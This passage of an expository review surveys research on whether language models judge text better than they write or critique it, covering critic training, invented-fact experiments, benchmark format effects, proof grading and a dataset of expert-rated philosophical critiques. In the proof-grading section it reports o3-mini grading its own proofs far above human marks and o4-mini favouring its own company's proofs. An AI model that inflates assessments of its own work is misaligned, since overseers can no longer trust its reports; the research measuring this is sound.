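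The labellers who decided which summary was better also missed flaws. They found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and in 78% when shown eight model-written critiques. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, labellers found it 27% of the time without the model's help and 45% of the time with it. Critiques can therefore help people even when they are less informative than the same model's verdicts.

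Finally, the researchers trained their models only to imitate human examples. A model trained this way is unlikely to write an objection that no labeller would have written, and its training doesn't reward it for finding a more serious flaw than the labeller found. The 2022 results therefore come from models with little training in criticism.

### Whether critiques improved the answers

A good critique should also help a writer revise. Saunders and colleagues had each model revise its summaries with and without a critique. They kept the original whenever the model judged it better than the revision, to avoid replacing good summaries with worse ones.

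Larger models improved their summaries both with and without a critique, while small models improved little or not at all. Revising with a critique seemed to beat revising directly only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. But the results were at least as good, and possibly better, when the model wrote eight direct revisions and picked the one it judged best. At that time, a model could therefore use its judging ability to improve a text without writing a critique.

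### Training critics with human preferences

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the edited code. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to score critiques by predicting these rankings, and used its scores as the reward for training CriticGPT.

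The inserted bugs made the critiques easier to judge, because contractors knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with one another more when they had a description of a bug, and critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse. These results fit Wei's point that developers can make a task easier to learn by preparing an answer key in advance.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained naturally occurring errors. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues estimated that without the special training, a model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few inserted bugs. The way developers trained earlier models may therefore explain much of the weakness of their critiques.

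CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial faults than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one. The researchers managed this trade-off with a search guided by the reward model. The search forces the critic to quote a piece of code, samples several comments on it, keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats. A bonus for each quoted passage controls the length of the final critique. Because the reward model judges comments while the critique is being written, a model's judging ability can directly improve its writing. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

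The training also seemed to carry over to other tasks. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique found a substantial fault in 24% of cases. Other contractors who rechecked such answers without critiques gave a similarly low rating to 6%. Part of the difference may be because the critic picked out suspicious answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of its critiques.

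These experiments compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of people and ChatGPT, but not with CriticGPT's own verdicts. They show that training can greatly improve critiques, but not whether it closes the CD gap, the difference between how well a model judges text and how well it critiques it.

### Training critics by the revisions they lead to

Another approach rewards a critic when its feedback helps a second model improve an answer. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the training signal is how often a critique leads to a revision that a judge prefers, so nobody has to grade the critique itself. The researchers reported better critiques and revisions on five tasks.

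A critic can do well under such a reward while its verdicts remain poor. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this on mathematics problems. Rewarding the critic for correct revised answers made it too cautious, and it encouraged the actor to leave its answers alone. Giving a larger reward for turning wrong answers into right ones made it too aggressive, and it also led the actor to make correct answers wrong. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognising the other.

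Their own method has two stages. The first rewards the critic for correct verdicts. The second also rewards it for correct revisions, and penalizes it for drifting too far from what it learned earlier. The results below are for a model with 3 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. The actor solved 36.9% of them without a critic. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward only the outcome of the revision.

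| How the critic was trained | Correct verdicts | Correct revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of selected critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Retroformer | 65.1% | 44.5% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Verdict rewards only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% |

On this test, verdict rewards improved judging much more than they improved feedback. Compared with imitation, they raised verdict accuracy by 12 points but the accuracy of revised answers by less than 2. CTRL led to equally good revisions, although its verdicts were 9 points less accurate. Judging and feedback improved by similar amounts on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where verdict rewards raised verdict accuracy by 6 points and the accuracy of revised answers by 8. The critic trained in both stages also gave more useful feedback when the researchers supplied the correct verdicts, which suggests that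 practice in judging had helped its critiques.

A model can learn to criticise its own proofs well enough to correct them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write and criticise proofs. At first, when the model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then based about a quarter of the model's reward on its self-assessment, including whether the flaws it named were real. After this training, its proofs of hard olympiad problems improved as it criticised and revised them up to seven times. With a much larger search, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

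Essays and reports are harder to study this way because they have no answer key. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested critics on creative writing and research reports. An LLM judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average these critiques hardly improved the revisions. Larger writer models followed the same critiques more closely and gained more from them. A correct objection may be too abstract for a weak writer to act on, so the quality of a revision depends on the writer as well as the critique.

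The researchers therefore trained a critic with 8 billion parameters, using a reward based on whether a critique targets a real weakness, whether the actor follows it, and whether that aspect of the text improves. They gave the same actor different kinds of feedback on the same first drafts to separate the effect of the critique from that of writing a second draft. The first drafts averaged 72.33 points on WritingBench, a writing test scored by a model.

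| Feedback on the first draft | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| A critique by an untrained model with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this text | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain from the trained critic would have come from a second draft alone. The large untrained critic added only half a point to the second draft's gain. Kim and colleagues then trained actors on the revised texts, and three students compared the results on 50 writing tasks. The students preferred the actor trained with the trained critic's feedback in 35 cases and the one trained with the large critic's feedback in 7. Training in criticism therefore made more difference than the critic's size. However, the study covers only small actors, and the absolute gains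 are modest.

### Facts that models learned to recognise before they could recall them

In all these experiments, a critique is longer than a verdict, it requires the model to find a particular flaw, and its wording matters. Davidson and colleagues removed most of these differences by testing single facts, which they invented so that they could control how often a model had seen each one.

The researchers created 150 facts about subjects such as medicine, politics and science, and wrote ten differently worded sentences stating each one. One fact was that an invented drug, Hoibalbali, cures an invented disease, Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained a smaller model (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) on these sentences. They then asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject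 a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in the training data. To check whether models were answering yes to anything familiar, they also asked whether Hoibalbali cures real diseases such as malaria.

While the models in the experiment were learning the facts, their verdicts improved before their answers did. At some points a model's verdicts were well above chance while it could name almost none of the answers, so guessing can't explain the gap. More training usually closed the gap, although the smaller Phi-4 model had one throughout. The training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the training sentences, didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

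Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost much of their ability to name the answers, while the accuracy of their verdicts fell more slowly and settled at a higher level. Larger models and models that had spent longer learning the invented facts retained their verdict accuracy better.

In the last phase, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models gave the new answer when asked to name the answer, but they often confirmed both the new one and the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. This happens because the new sentences never state that the old answer is wrong. Real texts often don't either. A report on a new chief executive, for example, may not mention the previous one. A model that writes up-to-date facts in its own essays may therefore still accept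 outdated ones in the essays it judges.

### The check on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

The researchers could not control what commercial models had learned, so they compared facts with different amounts of written coverage. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery from 2002 to 2024. The models often could neither produce nor verify older and more obscure facts. As coverage increased, their verdicts became accurate before their answers did, and they did well at both on the best-covered facts.

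For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its verdicts were therefore 84% accurate on average. Rescaling to correct for guessing lowers that to 68%, still well above its 50% accuracy at producing scores.

The averages over all three subjects look different after the same correction.

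| Model | Right answers | Right verdicts | Verdicts corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | Below chance |

The overall averages provide little evidence that these models recognise facts they can't produce, even though the gaps are large before correcting for guessing. A model that knows 45% of the facts and guesses on the rest would give right verdicts about 73% of the time, as GPT 5.4 did. The evidence comes instead from moderately covered facts, such as the basketball scores from around 2013, and from the controlled experiments. Refusals also affect the comparison, because several models declined to produce some answers but none declined to give a verdict.

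More reasoning did not help the models recall facts. With medium instead of low reasoning effort, GPT 5.4 still produced 45% of the answers. It accepted more correct statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%, down from 64%).

Davidson and colleagues also looked for the "multi-verse" state using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of popular songs. They asked models whether a song had held a given rank in a given week when another song had held it. The models were more likely to accept the wrong song if it had held that rank in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten, and the effect was strongest for songs from one week earlier or later. This resembles the result with the updated facts, although a model could also be confusing neighbouring weeks.

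### From single facts to critiques

The experiments with invented facts show that a model can judge better than it writes even when the answer is only a few words long. Limited training on a fact is therefore enough to produce a gap, even when the task requires no planning or long text. Similarly, a model that has seen a well-known objection a few times in training may accept it when someone states it but fail to raise it in its own critique.

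Davidson and colleagues' models saw the candidate answer, but a model that rates an argument usually doesn't see a candidate objection. In the summarisation experiment, the closest parallel to recognising an answer is judging whether a given critique is helpful, which is a separate task from judging the summary. Evidence that models recognise facts before they can recall them therefore doesn't show that they can detect a flawed argument before they can explain the flaw.

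Critiquing a new argument is even less like answering a question about a single fact. The flaw in an argument such as the one about Dahlia's beliefs may not appear in the training data, so the model has to work it out. It must then decide whether the flaw matters more than other possible objections and explain it to a reader who may not see it. Questions about single facts test none of these skills, and Davidson and colleagues deliberately excluded facts that require several steps of reasoning.

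## What happens when only the answer format changes

Researchers can also keep an existing test's questions and change only how the model has to answer. If the score drops, the model may lack an ability it seemed to have. But it may also have lost the chance to guess, lost hints in the answer options, or faced a stricter grader.

### Multiple choice and free answers

Chandak and colleagues ran their test on several benchmarks besides MMLU-Pro, giving the small model they trained the answer options without the questions. The model did better than guessing on every benchmark in the table. The last column rescales the scores to correct for guessing.

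| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained model, options only | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66 |

Wrong options written by a language model seem to give away more about the right answer. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten with the help of GPT-4 Turbo, and the trained model did better on it even though guessing had become harder. Such clues are also hard to remove. TruthfulQA v2 reduced its options to two because models could do well on the original by picking the odd one out.

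These results show that the options contain usable information, but not that ordinary models use it. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But Chandak and colleagues saw models use the options in another way. The models worked out an answer first and, if it wasn't among the options, tried again or went through the options one by one. The options thus let a model see that its first answer was wrong, which a free-form question doesn't.

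The researchers compared the two formats on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The model Qwen2.5-7B solved about 52% of them without answer options and significantly more with them. Its multiple-choice results poorly predicted which problems it could solve without options. Agreement between the formats was 0.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. In 85% of the mismatches, the model was right only with options.

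In another version, the model judged each option separately and earned credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. Its score fell to about 50%, almost the same as for free answers, but the agreement rose only to 0.43. The model was therefore succeeding on partly different problems in the two formats, so the similar scores don't show that both formats measure the same ability.

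On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores fell by more than 20% when models had to answer without multiple-choice options, and the best model scored 60%. Stricter grading is an unlikely explanation, because the automatic grader agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Unclear questions are also an unlikely cause, because the test included only questions that two people considered specific enough to answer without options. This filter removed more than half of the questions from the two benchmarks used.

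Part of the drop occurs because the model can no longer guess from a list of options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 70%. If it scored 80% with options, the other ten points would have to come from eliminating wrong options, checking its own answer against the list, or recognising an answer it couldn't produce. Only the last involves a gap between recognition and recall like the one in the experiments with invented facts.

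A new format can also change the task. For example, MMLU includes US medical licensing exam questions, which can describe a patient and list possible diagnoses. Removing the list tests whether a model can name the diagnosis unaided. Replacing the description with a conversation also requires the model to find out the relevant facts by asking. A model that does worse in conversation may have the same medical knowledge but ask the wrong questions. To separate the effect of removing the list from the effect of the conversation, researchers need to test both the written case and the conversation with and without the list.

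### Final answers and written proofs in mathematics

In early 2025, the best models matched top human contestants on the AIME, a US mathematics competition that asks only for final answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and experienced olympiad contestants graded the proofs. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, earned 30% of the points. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25%, and seven of the eleven earned less than 5%.

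The comparison changes more than the format, because the USAMO has harder problems than the AIME, which students take to qualify for it. But some failures came from the difference between answers and proofs. One problem asked for all whole numbers that meet a condition, with a proof. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers do, but then gave "2" as its boxed answer, and it averaged zero points on the problem. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. Models also often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always holds, which can be enough to find an answer but doesn't prove it.

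The models were not good judges of proofs either. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them a grading scheme and a correct solution and asked them to grade the attempts. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders gave them 0.9. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured proofs by the company's own models. The gap in 2025 was therefore between writing short answers and writing long arguments, not between good judging and bad writing.

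The gap closed quickly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants also write proofs. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 earned 98% on the 2026 USAMO. A panel of models graded those proofs, and people then reviewed all of them. The problems were different from those in 2025, but a change in difficulty could hardly explain a rise from 30% to 98%. In May 2026, when that study appeared, models could not yet reliably write research-level proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Later that year, models produced machine-checked proofs of problems that had been open for decades.

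Neither USAMO study isolates what closed the gap. Training that rewards the proof itself is a plausible cause, since it removes the incentive to stop at a boxed answer. The DeepSeek model described in the previous section, which learned to criticise and revise its own proofs, shows that such training can work. More capable base models and more computing time per problem probably helped too.

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that, as of May 2026, models still frequently claimed to prove false statements drawn from altered research results. Contestants can assume that the statement in an olympiad problem beginning "prove that" is true, which is a hint, much as answer options are. A model can write excellent proofs of true statements and still fail to notice that a statement is false.

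Grading an essay is only partly like grading a proof. The olympiad graders wrote a marking scheme for each problem and could adapt it when a model took another valid route, because they could still tell whether the argument was complete. A developer can write a rubric for an essay question, but experts may disagree about whether an unexpected thesis succeeds. The mathematics case shows that a large format gap can disappear within about a year, but it is little guide to how fast one would close for essays.

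### Writing and checking proofs of the same problems

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison using ProofGrid, a set of logic tests. Models write or check proofs in a small artificial language that the prompt explains in full, and a program grades their answers. The problems use abstract symbols, so subject knowledge helps little.

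On 400 fairly easy problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou graded every proof twice, once by the exact rules and once with a program that overlooked small slips, such as a missing semicolon or taking the left half of a statement instead of the right. Lenient grading raised scores by 19 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 60% to 94%, so most of the proofs it failed under the exact rules had failed only on notation. GPT-4o, which rarely found a proof at all, rose only from 10% to 15%.

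A change of notation can also make the task itself harder. The researchers took shorter problems, mostly from the same source, and asked for proofs in a Hilbert system, which allows only three kinds of starting statement and one rule of inference. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 99% of the original problems under lenient grading, but it solved 14% in this system. GPT-5.2 fell from 98% to 39%. Scores were low even with lenient grading because a Hilbert system also rules out the usual method of assuming something temporarily and seeing what follows, so the models had to find different and often longer proofs.

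For judging, models had to say whether each of 300 proofs was correct and, if not, identify the first error. Half of the proofs were faulty. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 51%, about chance, and the right full answer on 23%. Most of that drop comes from lucky guesses on faulty proofs, which no longer counted unless the model also identified the error. OpenAI's o3 fell from 92% to 82%. If it could answer fully for 84% of the proofs and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored 92% on verdicts and 88% on full answers, since a correct proof needs no explanation. The remaining drop of about six points would come from errors that o3 detected but couldn't identify, or that it described differently from the grading program.

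On a harder set, models wrote proofs for 300 problems and checked proofs of largely the same ones.

| Model | Wrote a correct proof | Checked correctly, all 300 proofs | Found the error, 53 faulty proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 96% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 84% | 64% |
| Grok 4 | 48% | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 87% | 60% |
| o3 | 22% | 83% | 52% |

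The middle column exaggerates how much better the models check proofs than write them, because a model that approved every proof would score 82%. A high score in the last column is harder to get by guessing, and there GPT-5.2's checking score is only 11 points above its writing score, down from 31. With only 53 faulty proofs, an 11-point difference could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 still score about 30 points higher at checking than at writing. The last column ignores false alarms, though, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct proofs. The researchers also made the faulty proofs by altering correct ones, for example by reversing a step's conclusion, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

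The remaining gap seems to reflect how hard it is to find a proof. Repairing the notation added only 3 to 5 points to these models' writing scores, except Grok 4, which gained 12. The best models wrote nearly all the proofs that follow a chain of simple implications, but none reached 40% on problems where the contradiction appears only after counting across many formulas. Those problems were not especially long. This fits the argument from complexity theory that a solution can be hard to find even when it is easy to check.

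Models also made errors in their proofs that they recognised when asked about them separately. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote that a statement A follows from "B or A". For each of nine leading models, Arkoudas and Batzoglou took one wrong step from every proof that contained such an error and asked the same model whether the conclusion followed. All nine rejected every wrong step and gave a counterexample, so they weren't just rejecting whatever they were shown. They also rated the questions easy.

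Some of these errors, though not all, may come from confusing labels, such as citing premise 16 instead of premise 15, which can't happen when the question spells out the formulas. Checking one step is also less work than tracking a whole proof, so the result shows that a model can know a rule and still fail to apply it throughout a long text. It doesn't show that the model would have found the bad step by rereading the proof.

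The researchers summarise these conflicts in a stability index, where x is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step it later rejects:

index = 1 − log(1 + 5x) / log 6

For GPT-5.2, 58 of 300 proofs, or about 19%, conflict with the model's own judgement. The paper interprets the model's index score of 0.62 as a nearly 40% chance of such a conflict, but this figure is too high because the index uses a logarithm, which magnifies small shares.

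### Reconstructing moral arguments

ProofGrid's problems have no subject matter, but a critic of an essay has to work out what an argument in ordinary language claims. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested part of this skill in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, using arguments from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Models saw the premises and had to supply the conclusion, or the reverse. One argument starts from the claim that it isn't irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts people off from reality, and concludes that pleasure isn't the only thing valuable in itself.

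An LLM judge matched each answer to a reference argument. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's claims that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference claims that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. A model that lists four conclusions, one of which is right, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.4. The researchers read one model's reasoning and found that it lost many points by giving such long lists. Models also lost points when they split a two-part reference claim into two correct halves, because the judge matched neither half to the whole.

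Follow-up tests gave five newer models different instructions. When told how many premises the argument had, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its score for supplying premises from 0.51 to 0.66, and other models gained similar amounts. Part of that gain comes from the hint, which a critic of a real essay wouldn't have. Explaining what counts as a conclusion raised some scores by about 0.1 without giving away the number. Asking for only the most likely conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20.

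With the best instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Kierans and colleagues chose those instructions after seeing the results, so these scores are biased upward. A fairer test gave every model the same instructions, which explained how answers would be graded and, where models had to supply premises, how many to give. The average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Format and hints therefore explain a moderate part of the low scores when every model gets the same instructions, and possibly more when the instructions are suited to each model.

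Removing the source passage barely lowered scores when models had to supply the conclusion, and often raised them. The models probably knew these standard arguments already, so the test may be a poor measure of how well they would reconstruct an unfamiliar one. It also had no multiple-choice version, so we can't tell how much better the models would have done at recognising the right premises. There were no human scores for comparison, and the judge agreed only moderately with a human rater, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.68 and a perfect 1 is due to the models.

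## Rating and writing critiques of philosophical arguments

A critic who understands what an argument claims must still judge whether it succeeds. Cooper and colleagues test this skill on what they call conceptual questions. People can't look up the answers to these questions and have no widely accepted method for finding them, but can make progress by weighing arguments. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer, which is empirical. The current version of their dataset is called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Its creators work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and at the AI company Anthropic.

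### Why experts rated arguments instead of conclusions

There is no answer key for grading a model's conclusion about free will, so Cooper and colleagues had experts rate arguments instead. They reasoned that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. Most major debates in philosophy are unresolved, but both sides often accept that certain arguments are important.

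Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should produce as much well-being as possible. Bob could object that it clashes with common intuitions about cases such as the trolley problem, in which saving several people requires killing one. He could also object that the theory breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite. Readers with different views of utilitarianism can agree that the infinity objection is harder to dispute but less central, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice limits her claim to finite cases.

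Every critique in the dataset responds to a particular position text, because the value of an objection depends on the text it answers. The September 2025 version had 442 position texts, including 168 adapted from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and 68 written mainly by models. It also had 951 critiques, just over half of them written by models. By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings.

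### The seven ratings

Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
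| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality × strength |

One position text recommends approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees them from having to vote strategically. Four experts rated a critique of this text, which was that strategy still matters. A voter who slightly prefers candidate A to B and hates C might most honestly vote for both A and B. But if C has no chance and B might beat A, the voter does better to vote only for A.

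| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength ratings differ by 0.39, but the overall ratings differ by only 0.08. One rater may think the critique refutes a minor claim, while another thinks it damages a larger claim without refuting it. Both can get a similar product, so the researchers use only the product when they score models.

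Under the rubric, a critic who writes only that most philosophers reject a view gets a strength of 0, because appeals to authority don't count. A critic who replies to a policy proposal that it could have downsides, but names none, also gets a 0, since anyone who made the proposal would already know that. Both statements may be true, so a critique can have a correctness of 1 and a strength of 0.

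A critique with nine bad arguments and one good one should generally get the same product of centrality and strength as a critique with only the good one. The errors can still lower the overall rating, so a perfect refutation surrounded by unclear and mistaken text may get only 0.5. A writer who lists many objections loses some credit but can still do fairly well if one succeeds.

### How the experts rated and discussed

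Emery Cooper rated almost every critique, and five other people rated parts of the first version. Rating a short critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes. The raters did not see who had written a critique, although Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious when a language model had.

When two ratings differed widely, the raters discussed why. A rater who had overlooked a point could add a new rating, but the original stayed on record. In discussions of the 52 critiques that several people rated, the organisers told raters to change a rating only because of the arguments, not merely because others disagreed. Raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique despite opposite views on whether its conclusion was right, which supports the idea that people can agree about arguments without agreeing about conclusions.

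Most large disagreements between raters arose because they read a position or critique differently, but some arose because their intuitions differed. One position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, it would be odd to say that a person born without legs is free to walk but a person whose government had their legs removed at birth is not. Four raters gave this critique overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, and they still disagreed after discussion.

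The raters were a small group that shared a rubric and discussed its use at length, so philosophers outside the group might agree with them less. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters could have produced different results.

### A critique that Claude Opus 4 overrated

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave an overall rating of 0.9 to the mistaken critique that finds an "ought" in the first premise of the Aunt Dahlia argument. Experts had rated that critique 0 to 0.05.

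In its written reasoning, Opus 4 noted that the premise describes what someone believes and is grammatically descriptive. This is why the critique fails, but the model then argued that the premise "smuggles in normative content", called this a well-known fallacy and gave the critique a strength of 0.9. Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest errors and a fairly typical one, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

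One of the dataset's two error measures adds up the differences between the model's ratings and the expert's. For critiques that are reasonably clear, the formula is:

error = 0.5 × overall difference + 0.2 × difference in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness difference + 0.1 × clarity difference + 0.05 × dead-weight difference + 0.05 × single-issue difference

Cooper gave the mistaken critique 0 for overall quality, strength and correctness. Opus 4 gave it 0.9, 0.9 and 1, and matched Cooper on the other four dimensions. Opus 4's error on this critique was therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, had an average error of 0.211 over the dataset.

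The researchers used the same measure to compare GPT-5 with human experts, taking Cooper's first ratings as the standard.

| Expert | Critiques compared | Expert's error | GPT-5's error on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts' errors show how much two careful people differ. GPT-5's errors were about 30% to 50% larger than the experts', so it was clearly below expert level, but closer to it than comparing its errors with zero would suggest.

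### Scoring the order of critiques

The other measure is the weighted pairwise error. Suppose experts rate three critiques of one position 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model swaps the top two. The model orders the other two pairs correctly, so its only error is the 0.4 gap between the swapped critiques' expert ratings, and its average error over the three pairs is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Reversing the whole order would give an average error of (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. Giving all three the same rating would give half that, about 0.27, which is also the average for random ratings.

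A model that rates the three critiques 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 makes no error on this measure, because it ranks them in the right order. Unlike squared error, the measure doesn't depend on how high or low the ratings are overall. In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a program that always gives the dataset's average rating.

Random ratings had an average error of 0.173 on the first version of the dataset, so a judge that got every pair wrong would have had an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is about 23% of that maximum. OpenAI's o3-pro (0.083) and Claude Opus 4.1 (0.090) were too close to GPT-5 for the test to separate them reliably. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had an error of 0.146, and the small model GPT-4.1 nano did no better than random.

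The "thinking" modes of 2025, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, made little difference. Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were within the margin of error. The prompt asked all models to think step by step, so this compared two amounts or kinds of reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suspected that developers had trained these modes mainly on mathematics and code, and that the training did not carry over to philosophical arguments.

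### Scores in 2026

LMCA scores are now correlations with expert ratings. Epoch AI multiplies them by 100, so the estimated ceiling is about 85. The pairwise errors from 2025 don't convert into these scores because the two metrics measure different things.

LMCA also makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. Two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench, make up 20% each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model fails if it gives a claim a 30% probability but gives a 40% probability to that claim and another both being true. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about choices that someone has predicted in advance. Epoch AI estimates that guessing scores 40% on DTBench, and the index rescales results so that guessing earns 0.

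If an ideal judge would score 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests, the ceiling of the index is:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, on 10 August 2026. The other two tests can add at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. The best LMCA scores were well below 85, and the researchers loosely estimated that scores would start to approach the ceiling in about a year. DTBench had little room left for higher scores, because Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly.

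Scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, but the ranking doesn't always match general capability. Fable 5 was Anthropic's top model on many other benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 on the index, even though the researchers used Opus 5's answers where Fable 5 refused to reply.

All three tests ask for ratings, probabilities, rankings or choices. A model can therefore reach the top of the index without composing an argument.

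### What the dataset shows about writing

In the first version of the dataset, long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong, while those by models were disproportionately weak. But Cooper and colleagues had used LLM judges to help select the model-written ones. They had models write many critiques, kept some that the judges disagreed about or rated highly, and then picked the most suitable and interesting by hand.

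This selection could have made the model-written critiques worse or better than usual. Selecting for disagreement favours convincing-sounding critiques with a hidden flaw, while selecting for high ratings favours good critiques and ones that fool the judges. The weak average is therefore little evidence of what a model writes on an ordinary attempt. The critiques also came from models from 2025 or earlier.

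Some of the weaknesses seem specific to writing. Models occasionally made a correct point and then continued in a way that showed they had not understood it, so the raters had to decide how much credit the point deserved. A model that only gives a rating never has to develop a point, so the same misunderstanding could remain hidden.

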